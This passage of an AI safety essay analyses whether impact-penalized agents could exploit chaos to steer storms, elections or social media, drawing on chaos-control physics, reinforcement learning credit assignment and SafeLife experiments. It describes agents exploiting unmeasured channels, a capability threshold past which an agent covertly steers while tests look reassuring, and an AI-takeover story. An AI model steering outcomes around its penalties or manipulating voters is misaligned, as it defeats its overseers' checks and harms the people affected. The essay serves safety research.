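The ten-coast example assumes that the agent can raise the chance of a storm on the industrial coast from 0.1 to 0.8. Whether a real agent could do this depends on how far ahead it can forecast and how hard it can push. The growth law for chaotic systems limits both.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose an agent knows the present state of the atmosphere with an error δ₀, and its forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. Setting δ₀ · e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for the time T gives the prediction horizon:

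T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

In the toy atmosphere where differences double every two days, an agent that knows temperatures to a tenth of a degree can forecast them to within one degree for 6.6 days. Each tenfold improvement in its instruments adds another 6.6 days, so instruments a million times better extend the forecast only to about 46 days.

Better measurements probably help less in the real atmosphere. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a model in which small eddies grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive halvings of the error added two days, one day, half a day and so on, no instrument could add more than four days in total. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a set of discussion notes from a research group, puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days.

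Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, derived a similar limit for an idealized, frictionless pinball table. The ball bounces between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of at least L = 5 cm between them. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points separated by a small angle, d/(R cos θ), where θ measures how far off-centre they hit. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is

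d′ ≥ 2L · d/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) · d = 5d

An error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, reaches at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk would miss it. Measuring the position to a tenth of a millimetre would make about three bounces predictable. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine more, and quantum mechanics rules out predicting much further.

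### Correcting instead of predicting

Heninger concluded that chaos limits how skilled any intelligence can be, because nobody can plan around what they can't predict. Professional pinball players mostly avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them.

But the 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, where the player could measure again and correct the ball's course with a half-millimetre nudge. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without forecasting more than one bounce ahead. Professionals do a cruder version of this when they catch the ball.

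This works only if the corrections come often enough. Someone who could look only after every fourth bounce would face an error of about 6 cm, three times the radius of a disk. Each nudge must also be at least as large as the error that has built up since the previous one. An agent that keeps observing the weather therefore doesn't need a long forecast, but it does need frequent measurements and enough physical influence to act on them.

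### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Physicists have used chaos in this way since Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular rhythm. A chaotic system contains infinitely many repeating cycles. All are unstable, so it never stays on one for long. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of these cycles, and choose the most useful one.
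2. From the same records, work out how the system drifts away from the cycle and how a small change to some adjustable setting moves it.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the cycle by itself.
4. Change the setting slightly, so that the next state falls on a path leading back to the cycle.
5. Measure again and repeat.

No step requires the system's equations. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the idea with a formula that produces each value of x from the last:

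xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

At r = 3.8 the sequence is chaotic. It would stay at 0.7368 forever if it started exactly there, but any small distance from that value grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step. Starting from 0.7468, the next values are 0.719, 0.769, 0.676 and 0.832. A controller can prevent this by adjusting r. Raising r to 3.893 for one step brings x to 0.7361, and lowering it to 3.793 for the next brings x to 0.7368. After that, the corrections are tiny, because the controller is only holding x at a value where it could stay without control.

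But the controller may have to wait a long time for the system to come close enough for a small nudge to work. In this example, halving the largest permitted nudge doubles the average wait. The wait also grows quickly with the number of dimensions the system moves in. Macau and Grebogi (2008), in *Controlling Chaos*, estimate it at roughly ε^(−D) steps, where ε is the width of the neighbourhood the system must enter and D is the system's dimension there. If the neighbourhood is one hundredth of the system's full range, the wait is about 10,000 steps in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, and weather has far more than ten dimensions.

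Targeting avoids most of the wait by steering the system towards a chosen state. *Macau and Grebogi* describe a procedure that starts with all the states a small nudge could produce, which form a short line. The controller uses a model to run this line forward in time, and chaos stretches it until it winds through much of the system's range. The controller also runs a small region around the target backward in time. Where the two meet, the controller can trace a path back to the start to find the nudge that leads to the target. As the target shrinks, the time needed to reach it grows only logarithmically. In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), targeting cut the time from 10¹⁰ units to about 10.

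*Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced targeting and found that it could tolerate a little noise and small model errors. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the “butterfly effect”) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment in which targeting worked on a physical system.

Space engineers had already done something similar with ISEE-3, a probe that monitored the solar wind heading towards Earth. According to NASA, the probe completed that mission in 1981, and in August 1982 the agency agreed to send it to Comet Giacobini-Zinner. It flew past the Moon five times, the last time at a height of about 120 km, and reached the comet in 1985. Ott's encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (2006) explains that the project depended on the chaotic motion of a spacecraft under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon, which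 let small manoeuvres have large effects. The probe had far too little fuel left to fly to the comet directly. Ott describes the remaining fuel as a small amount, whereas The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* reported that the probe had started with a generous supply and used less than expected.

A spacecraft is relatively easy to steer through chaos because it has only a few coordinates, engineers know its equations well, and hardly anything else disturbs it. The atmosphere is harder to steer because it is chaotic everywhere at once. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered how to control patterns in systems spread out over space an open question.

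### Turning Fiona into Sandy

Researchers can now use weather models to search directly for useful disturbances. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the atmosphere that would have made Hurricane Fiona behave like Hurricane Sandy. Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and struck Nova Scotia, while Sandy turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. The researchers wanted plausible examples of extreme storms for studying hazards, and were not trying to control the weather.

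The search for changes to the starting state used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with machine learning. The model is differentiable, so a computer can work backward from a forecast to find how each part of the starting state affected it. The search minimized a score that measured how far the forecast was from a very deep low near Sandy's landfall after 48 hours, and that also penalized changes to the starting state and short-lived noise. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm turned sharply west and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. Without the changes, the model produced a storm of 976 hectopascals near Nova Scotia. The real Sandy's minimum was 940.

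Most of the effect came from outside the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes around Fiona, the hurricane still went north, a little later. The changes elsewhere, mainly to a trough in the jet stream, produced a weaker version of the Sandy-like storm on their own. The same search worked on four other Atlantic hurricanes.

None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting temperatures, of about the same size as the optimized changes, came close to the Sandy-like storm. This suggests that the storm's probability under such changes is below about 0.3%. The selection calculation for fan schedules assumed that one schedule in a hundred would work, but here an agent picking from 100 random options would probably find none. A search guided by the model's sensitivity to small changes does much better than random sampling.

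The score's penalty on changes is a kind of impact penalty, but it applies to the size of the initial disturbance rather than its consequences. Making it ten times heavier weakened the storm, but the central pressure was still 950 hectopascals, much lower than the 976 in the unaltered forecast. Penalizing the size of an agent's disturbance therefore only weakly limits its consequences.

The study has serious limits as evidence about real storms. The model's grid cells were roughly 300 km wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and its unaltered simulation of Fiona was far weaker than the real storm. Finer versions of NeuralGCM gave similar results when started from the same altered state, but Hakim and Agrawal did not test that state in a conventional high-resolution model. The altered trough was also about as cold as any that weather balloons have recorded over Virginia at that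 time of year. Although the changes were small by a meteorologist's standards, they altered the atmosphere over a vast area in a single instant and lowered Fiona's initial central pressure by 8 hectopascals, which no arrangement of cooling fans could do.

### Producing the push in a real atmosphere

Finding a push in a model is easier than making it work outdoors, because the model contains no disturbances except the ones the experimenter put there. In a real atmosphere, the agent's ignorance grows at the same rate as the effect of its push. Let ε be the size of the push. Its effect becomes large after (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε), and the forecast fails after (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀). Subtracting one from the other gives the time during which the agent can both cause a large effect and know where it will lead:

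W = (1/λ) · ln(ε/δ₀)

If the push is smaller than the error, W is negative and the agent can't aim a storm with a single push. The next table uses the toy atmosphere, sets the push at 0.01 degrees, and counts a change of one degree as a large effect.

| Agent's error δ₀ | Forecast lasts | Push has a large effect after | Time in which the agent can aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 6.6 days | 13.3 days | None |
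| 0.01° | 13.3 days | 13.3 days | None |
| 0.001° | 19.9 days | 13.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 0.0001° | 26.6 days | 13.3 days | 13.3 days |

The agent changes the weather by the same amount in every row, but the result is an incidental effect in the first row, while in the last the agent has nearly two weeks in which it could choose the result. Each improvement in measurement adds only a few days to the forecast, but those days can make steering possible.

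The error δ₀ has to include everything the agent doesn't know about, such as aircraft, traffic, passing clouds and the fans of other data centres. A rough estimate shows how far a single site is from competing with all this. A data centre giving off 100 megawatts of heat could warm the lowest kilometre of air over a square 100 km across by about 0.0007 degrees in a day. If the agent knows the temperature of that air to within 0.1 degrees, its ignorance is about 140 times its push. (A well-chosen push at a sensitive moment would do better than this, but the agent can vary only some of its heat, which makes things worse.)

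Repeated corrections make prediction easier but do less to reduce the power needed to steer. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would require readjusting inputs daily as new uncertainties grew. In the toy atmosphere, an error of 0.1 degrees grows by about 0.04 degrees a day, and offsetting that growth over the same block of air would take between five and six gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A single data centre can't affect the air that much, but an agent coordinating a great many of them might.

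Very small actions may not affect the weather. In *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter to a physics magazine, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules absorbs such a small movement. They accept that the equations that model the weather are sensitive to their starting conditions. If they are right, a small household robot might have no incidental effect on hurricanes, and the claim that every action changes the weather is too strong. A data centre's exhaust is a much larger disturbance, so the argument doesn't obviously apply to it.

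### Elections, markets and social media

An agent may need much less foresight to steer people than to steer storms, because it often knows in advance which way its push will move them. A reminder to vote, sent only to one candidate's supporters, helps that candidate whatever else happens. Suppose the reminders add 500 votes in an even race. If the agent can forecast the margin to within 20,000 votes, the reminders raise the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. If it can forecast the margin to within 1,000 votes, they raise that chance to about 69%. The effect still depends on the size of the push relative to the uncertainty, but the uncertainty usually shrinks as election day approaches.

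Social media amplifies posts by contagion. If each reader of a post brings in 1.2 more, then after ten rounds of sharing the newest wave of readers is about six times as large as the first. It may be hard to predict which post will spread widely, but a recommendation system can try a thousand, measure within minutes which are spreading, and promote those. Promotion strongly affects how far a post spreads, and the system gets the frequent measurements that steering requires, whereas a cooling agent gets data from only one hurricane season a year.

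Markets are harder to exploit by forecasting. AI Impacts expects markets to be somewhat chaotic, but thinks it matters more that people look for patterns and respond to them. If prices reliably rose on Fridays, traders would buy on Thursdays until the pattern disappeared. But a large purchase tends to push the price up, so an agent with enough money has some control even where its forecasts are poor.

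Chaos also limits how well an agent can steer individuals. AI Impacts discusses a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI's machines killing everyone. It calls such a plan ridiculous because chaos would break the chain of predictions. Some activity in the brain becomes unpredictable within a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. But an agent doesn't need a long chain of exact predictions if it knows how people tend to react and can adjust as it goes.

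Deliberate exploitation will therefore probably become feasible in elections and on social media well before it does in the weather. These channels are also easier for a penalty to cover. A designer can compute the penalty with a model that predicts how voters respond to reminders, but that model must be as good as the one the agent plans with.

### When better foresight changes behaviour

Yudkowsky warned that an impact penalty may seem to work until the agent's model includes chaos, at which point every action starts to incur the maximum penalty. If the agent responded by doing nothing, the failure might at least be easy to notice, and its designers could get it working again by exempting effects that the penalty's model can't predict.

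Better foresight can then cause a second change that is harder to notice. With the numbers from the ten-coast example (0.10 for closing the factories, 0.02 for the wasted cooling), the agent gains from steering only if it can raise the chance of closure by more than 0.2. An agent that could raise it by 0.15 would cool normally, and its fan logs would look like those of an agent that couldn't steer. Once the agent can raise the chance by more than 0.2, it switches to the odd pattern, even though its goal and penalty haven't changed.

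A penalty can prevent this switch if it is computed from the agent's own forecasts, but not if it is computed from a weaker weather model. Tests run below the threshold would not reveal this difference. If an agent's ignorance is 140 times its push and halves every year, those tests could keep giving reassuring results for about seven years.

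## Which uses of unmeasured channels reward-based training can reinforce

The storm-steering agents discussed so far worked out that a hurricane would help. Engineers rarely program such reasoning. They usually train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. This could produce an agent that uses a channel without representing it. But the algorithm works from rewards, so it can reinforce the use of a channel only if that use affects the reward.

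### How training credits an action

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. In the basic policy-gradient method, the algorithm changes θ in proportion to the average, over many attempts, of

∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Gₜ − V(sₜ))

Here Gₜ is the reward the agent collected from step t onward, and V(sₜ) is the average reward it collects from situation sₜ onward. Changing θ in the direction of the first factor makes the chosen action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

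In any single attempt, Gₜ mixes the effect of the action with luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) describes credit assignment as separating the two. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the difference with a game that has two branches. On the skill branch, the player's last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides it, whatever the player does. If the player acts at random, the average reward is 0.5 on both branches. The right action on the skill branch beats this average by 0.5 every time, so the algorithm keeps making it more likely. On the luck branch, every action beats the average half the time and falls short half the time, so the adjustments cancel out.

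A fan schedule that disturbs chaotic weather is like an action on the luck branch. In the ten-coast example, closing the factories adds 0.10 to the score and the odd fan pattern wastes 0.02 of cooling.

| Fan pattern | Score if factories stay open | Score if they close | Chance that they close | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Odd, with an unpredictable effect on storms | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
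| Odd, with a predictable effect on storms | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the odd pattern changes the storm's track every summer. After a lucky summer it scores 0.97 and the algorithm makes the pattern more likely, but in nine summers out of ten it scores only 0.87. Training eventually removes the pattern because it wastes cooling, not because it changes the storm's track. Training therefore doesn't discourage normal cooling that scatters storms either.

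Training can detect a pattern sooner if it shifts the odds of closure more. If a pattern wasted no cooling and raised the chance of closure from 0.10 to 0.11, the gain would be 0.001 per summer, and reaching twice the statistical error would take about 7,500 summers of each pattern. A pattern that raised the chance to 0.8 would be detectable after a handful of summers.

Luck can still change the policy in the meantime. Many current methods compare each attempt with others at the same task, and Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that the network learns from an attempt only if its reward differs from the others in its group. Suppose an agent runs eight simulated summers with equally good cooling, and a stray storm raises the score of one by closing the factories. Without the storm, all eight scores would be equal and the network wouldn't change. With the storm, the common practice of dividing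 by the group's standard deviation gives the lucky schedule a credit of 2.6 and each of the others −0.4. In the next group, luck will favour some other schedule. An agent could learn a harmless preference for a schedule that was merely lucky, but that preference wouldn't enable it to steer storms.

Training thus responds, like a forecast-comparison penalty, to whether an action changes the probabilities. But training averages actual outcomes, in the world or in a simulator, while the penalty relies on a model. If the fans do change the probabilities and the penalty's model leaves this out, training can reinforce the effect while R stays at 0.

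### Gradients through chaos

Averaging over thousands of summers is slow. With a differentiable simulator, a computer can instead calculate the gradient directly, by the backward method that Hakim and Agrawal used on Hurricane Fiona. Over periods much longer than their 48 hours, chaos spoils the calculation. The effect of the starting state s₀ on a later state s_T is a product with one factor for each step:

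∂s_T/∂s₀ = (∂s_T/∂s_{T−1}) · … · (∂s₂/∂s₁) · (∂s₁/∂s₀)

In the toy atmosphere, differences grow by a factor of about 1.41 each day, so after forty days they are about a million times larger. The resulting gradient is correct for an infinitesimal change in that one summer, but the next summer's gradient is just as large and may point in an unrelated direction.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) measured this on Ant, a simulated walking robot. The variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps, even though the score averaged over many random runs varied smoothly. Averaging N runs reduces the error only by a factor of √N, so an error a million times larger takes a trillion times as many runs to average out. When Metz and colleagues computed gradients back through all 400 steps, no setting they tried produced a useful policy.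 Using shorter stretches worked for a narrow range of lengths, but very short ones typically produced a robot that lunged a short distance and stopped. *PIPPS* (2019) had already argued that once the variance explodes, a single sample carries essentially no information about how to improve the average.

*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a later survey of differentiable simulators, supports the result and shows when it applies. In its test with a chain of springs, the spread of the gradients stopped growing when the chain bounced off one wall and flew away, but kept increasing over the periods tested when the chain had two walls to bounce between.

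These findings concern gradients computed through the physics simulation. Metz and colleagues recommend "black-box" methods, which use only the scores. One of these, PPO, easily beat all their gradient-based attempts on Ant, so chaos doesn't prevent an agent from learning to walk. Black-box methods work because they follow the average score, which doesn't show which coast a chaotic storm happened to hit.

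Sometimes even the score has no usable slope. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, proved that the score can become a fractal function of θ when

λ > −ln γ

which means that differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them. In the toy atmosphere, this condition holds unless rewards lose at least 29% of their weight with each day of delay. If they lose 1% a day, the theorem guarantees only that a change of size d in θ alters the score by at most a constant times d^0.029. Making the change a million times smaller lowers that limit by just a third. (The theorem covers policies without randomness and tasks that never end. Over a finite period with smooth physics the score does have a slope, though it may be extremely steep.)

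Randomness in the policy smooths out this roughness. If the agent adds noise with standard deviation σ to each action, the algorithm in effect uses the score averaged over neighbouring actions. A ripple in the score with wavelength w keeps a fraction e^(−2π²σ²/w²) of its height. This fraction is 82% when w is ten times σ, and about three billionths when w equals σ.

In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), the same three researchers showed that this smoothing can help or hurt. A simulated hopping robot learned to stand when σ was 0.05 or 0.5. Training failed at 0.005, which smoothed the score too little, and at 5, which smoothed away the solution. They also tried to balance a drone with two propellers, which flips over unless both push equally hard. The drone isn't chaotic, but policies close to its best one perform badly. Even when training started at the best policy,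 it moved away after one round and never returned.

If an agent used a fan schedule to steer a storm forty days ahead, only a very narrow range of schedules would earn the reward. In the toy atmosphere, the agent would have to reproduce its disturbance to within a millionth of a degree to get the same weather to within one degree. Ordinary exploration noise would be larger than that, so the reward would average over all the storms the fans could cause.

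### Chaos with frequent feedback

Training can work in a chaotic system if the agent observes the result of each push before chaos obscures it. Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, trained agents to calm the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos spread out over space. *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026) describes an agent with even less control, which at each moment could only leave one setting of the chaotic Lorenz system alone or raise it by 1%. The system is chaotic when that setting is held at either value, but the agent learned to produce a stable cycle by switching between the two.

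These agents repeatedly make small adjustments to the system. Each adjustment has a predictable short-term effect, and the reward arrives soon enough to reflect it. Reinforcement learning is less reliable when the agent has only noisy, partial measurements. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) addresses this by adding a predictive model and a method for estimating the system's full state.

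A cooling agent has much worse conditions for learning. It measures the air at only a few points, its score in April doesn't depend on where a storm will form, and the storm comes months later, after thousands more fan decisions. A closure 120 days away would count for 30% of its value if rewards lost 1% of their weight per day, and for three millionths if they lost 10% per day.

### Memorized chaos in repeatable simulators

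Chaotic weather looks random only because nobody can repeat it exactly. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) emphasize that chaos normally follows fixed rules. They imagine two starting states that differ by the smallest amount a computer can represent, one leading to success and the other to failure. Standard methods average the two outcomes into a value that matches neither. Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat a perfectly observed system with no randomness as a special case, since practical problems usually involve noisy sensors or random exploration, but a simulator can easily be such a system.

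A clear example comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games for testing AI agents. It originally started each game in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always gave the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute keeps a tree of every history of moves and screens it has encountered. Because outcomes never vary, it needs to try a move only once at each point in the tree to learn where it leads. It works backward from the ends of the branches to value each move, then replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. It can do this without learning what objects in the game look like or how they move.

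In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which add a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous move instead of the new one. A sequence of 20 moves, each different from the last, is then carried out unaltered only about three times in a thousand. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen.

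| Game | Brute, exact repeats | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact repeats | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

The Brute lost most of its score in all three games, while DQN lost little or nothing. Varying only the start of each game, as some researchers had done with a random number of idle steps, doesn't work as well. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well because everything after the start remains repeatable. *First return, then explore* (2020), which introduced an exploration method for these games, tested its agents with both idle starts and sticky actions.

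The same thing could happen with simulated weather. If every training summer starts from an identical atmosphere, a given fan schedule always brings the same storm. Similar schedules still bring unrelated storms, so near misses give no guidance, but a schedule that works once will work every time. If one schedule in a hundred closes the factories, random trial will find one after about a hundred summers on average, and training can then reinforce it. So training *could* produce a fan rhythm that pushes storms towards factories, in an agent with no representation of storms, provided that the simulator repeats exactly. (Not all simulators do. Metz and colleagues mention that rounding on specialized chips can add randomness of its own.)

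In the real world, the memorized schedule would stop working, because no summer would match the simulated one. The agent would keep wasting a little cooling and would affect storms at random, so its effect on the weather would become incidental. But someone who tested it in the original simulator would see the storm hit the factories every time and might conclude that the agent could forecast. Changing the simulator's starting temperature by a millionth of a degree would help distinguish memorization from forecasting. With a memorized schedule, the storm would hit the factories only at the chance rate, while an agent that was forecasting from good measurements would choose a new schedule.

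### Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio

Other unmeasured channels work the same way every time, even in the physical world. Two electronics experiments show that a search can find and use such channels without foresight. Both used evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, but evolutionary search also keeps whatever raises the score.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a search to design a circuit on a real chip. Software could connect the chip's logic cells in any pattern, and the search controlled 100 of them through a string of 1,800 bits. The circuit had to give one output voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither. The cells react in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

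The search began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the difference between the average outputs for the two frequencies. Higher-scoring strings produced more offspring, with random mutations. The best of the original 50 output a constant five volts regardless of the tone. After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect. The experiment took two to three weeks.

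To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that held cells at constant values and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 cells had to be left free. Some of those had no connected path to the output, so they must have influenced it in some other way, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. An impact penalty based on the chip's wiring diagram would have counted these influences as zero.

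The influences were the same at every test, so they raised the score consistently and the search could build on them. They also made the circuit depend on its surroundings. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. More training couldn't repair a memorized storm schedule this way in real weather, because slightly different conditions would require an entirely different schedule.

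*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Early attempts that rewarded only oscillation had failed, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

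Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted. The search had turned the board's printed tracks into an aerial. The output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand near. One group of circuits from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as part of the circuit. Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

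Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation couldn't have produced the radio, because the person who writes a simulation decides in advance what can interact with what. Similarly, if a cooling agent's training simulator has no weather outside the building, training can't reinforce any use of the weather, however poor the penalty is. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning in a real data centre.

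### Three predictions

If credit assignment works as described, training should mostly produce agents that neglect unmeasured effects. An agent will cause these effects when they accompany a good way of doing the task, but it won't seek or avoid them for their own sake. This fits Li and Shi's finding that agents trained only on outcomes broke outcome-neutral rules in nearly every episode. An experimenter could test the prediction in a simulator where storms don't affect the score, by counting the storms an agent causes over cities before and after training. A systematic rise or fall that better cooling didn't explain would refute the prediction.

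Training should also lead agents to exploit predictable unmeasured channels, whether or not the agents represent those channels internally. For this to happen, the agent must find the channel through exploration, and the gain in reward must be large enough to detect despite the noise. Recommendation systems meet these conditions much better than cooling agents because they get fast feedback. A test could give agents a reliable shortcut that raises their reward but that the penalty doesn't measure. The prediction would be wrong if most agents failed to adopt the shortcut after trying it often enough for the gain to be clear.

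Finally, agents should be able to steer outcomes through true chaos only if they bring general planning ability from other tasks, because reward from the storms can't teach them to do it. This would be false if an agent trained from scratch on cooling alone, with different weather every summer and feedback too late for corrections, sent storms to the useful coast more often than chance in weather it hadn't seen in training. The agents that stabilized chaotic equations don't refute this, because frequent feedback made the effect of each push predictable.

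The opposing view is that training on long, hard tasks builds this planning ability. Such training rewards forecasting, comparing plans, running simulations and correcting mistakes, whatever the task is about. An agent that learned these skills on software or scientific projects could run a weather model and search for a useful push, much as Hakim and Agrawal did, without having been rewarded for affecting a storm. Since developers are trying to build agents that can handle unfamiliar problems, the exception in the third prediction might cover most advanced agents.

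The chaos-control experiments give mixed evidence about whether skills carry over to new conditions. Botteghi and colleagues found that an agent trained on one version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation couldn't control another, while an agent trained on many versions could. That suggests broad training helps, although the new version lay within the agent's training range. In a separate task, agents each learned to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a flowing fluid under one of three flow conditions, and none performed acceptably under the other two. But these were small networks trained for a single purpose, so their failures are weak evidence about an agent that can read a meteorology textbook and write its own simulation.

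A more direct experiment would train some agents on long projects and others on short exercises, with no weather in either. Both groups would then get the same weather model, the same fans and a score that rises when the factories close. If only the agents trained on long projects learned to steer the simulated storms, the opposing view would be right about where the ability comes from. Training scores would then give developers little warning, because an agent could become able to steer storms without ever having practised it.

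## What trained agents do when a penalty or test leaves a gap

The evidence on whether impact-penalized agents exploit butterfly effects is indirect, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which such an agent could raise its score by steering a chaotic system. Some researchers have trained agents to steer chaotic equations without an impact penalty, and others have penalized agents in unpredictable environments where steering would have earned them nothing. There is more evidence about language models, which often encounter gaps in tests and rules, but those gaps have little to do with chaos.

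*Restoring Chaos Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent, trained without an impact penalty, that learned to nudge the three settings of the Lorenz system so that it stayed chaotic instead of coming to rest. The agent succeeded just as well when the researchers blocked its nudges to two of the settings, so it must have been working through the third. Blocking one of a penalized agent's routes in the same way, and checking whether it still succeeds, could show which route it was using.

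An online post, *impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia*, describes a way to test a penalty. The designers make the agent care only about its reward over the next k steps, then offer it an enormous reward for something a working penalty should rule out, such as blowing up the moon. If the agent tries to do it, the penalty has failed. If the reward were for causing a storm, k would need to be fairly large. In the toy atmosphere, a push of 0.01 degrees takes thirteen days to have a large effect, so an agent that cared only about the coming week would ignore the storm whether or not the penalty worked.

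### Penalized agents in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Some patterns never change and others oscillate, but many grow in ways that are hard to predict.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a grid world to test whether agents cause side effects. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns points for filling blue squares or removing red cells, then leaves through an exit. Green patterns break easily but don't affect the reward, so they represent everything a designer forgot to mention. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random, so a yellow pattern soon grows back if the agent walks through it.

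Measuring damage is awkward in such a world. Suppose that each yellow square is alive 30% of the time. Two unrelated boards will then differ at 42% of those squares, so comparing the final board with the one that would have existed without the agent would show a huge effect that means nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley instead let both worlds run on for 1,000 more steps, recorded how often each square held a living cell of each colour, and compared the frequencies. The yellow squares are alive 30% of the time in both worlds and add nothing to the score. A green cell that the agent destroyed goes from 100% to 0% and adds a full point. If a cell has moved d squares, it adds

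tanh(d/5)

which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five.

This is a forecast comparison that uses observed frequencies in place of the agent's forecasts, so an agent can't score zero merely by being ignorant. But it also misses brief events. If an agent sent one surge of yellow cells at a chosen square and the pattern then went back to normal, 1,000 later steps would average the surge away. (If the surge killed a green pattern on its way, the dead cells would still count.)

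Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only to test finished agents. In training, they tried a much cruder penalty for every cell that differs from the starting board. On levels without spawners, this made agents somewhat safer but worse at the task. Without a penalty, agents that had to create patterns completed 48% of the task and did 35% of the possible damage to green cells. At a penalty of 1.0 per cell they completed 42% and did 21% of the damage, and at 2.0 they completed 27% and did 13%.

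The results were stranger on levels with spawners. The table shows agents that had to remove red cells.

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

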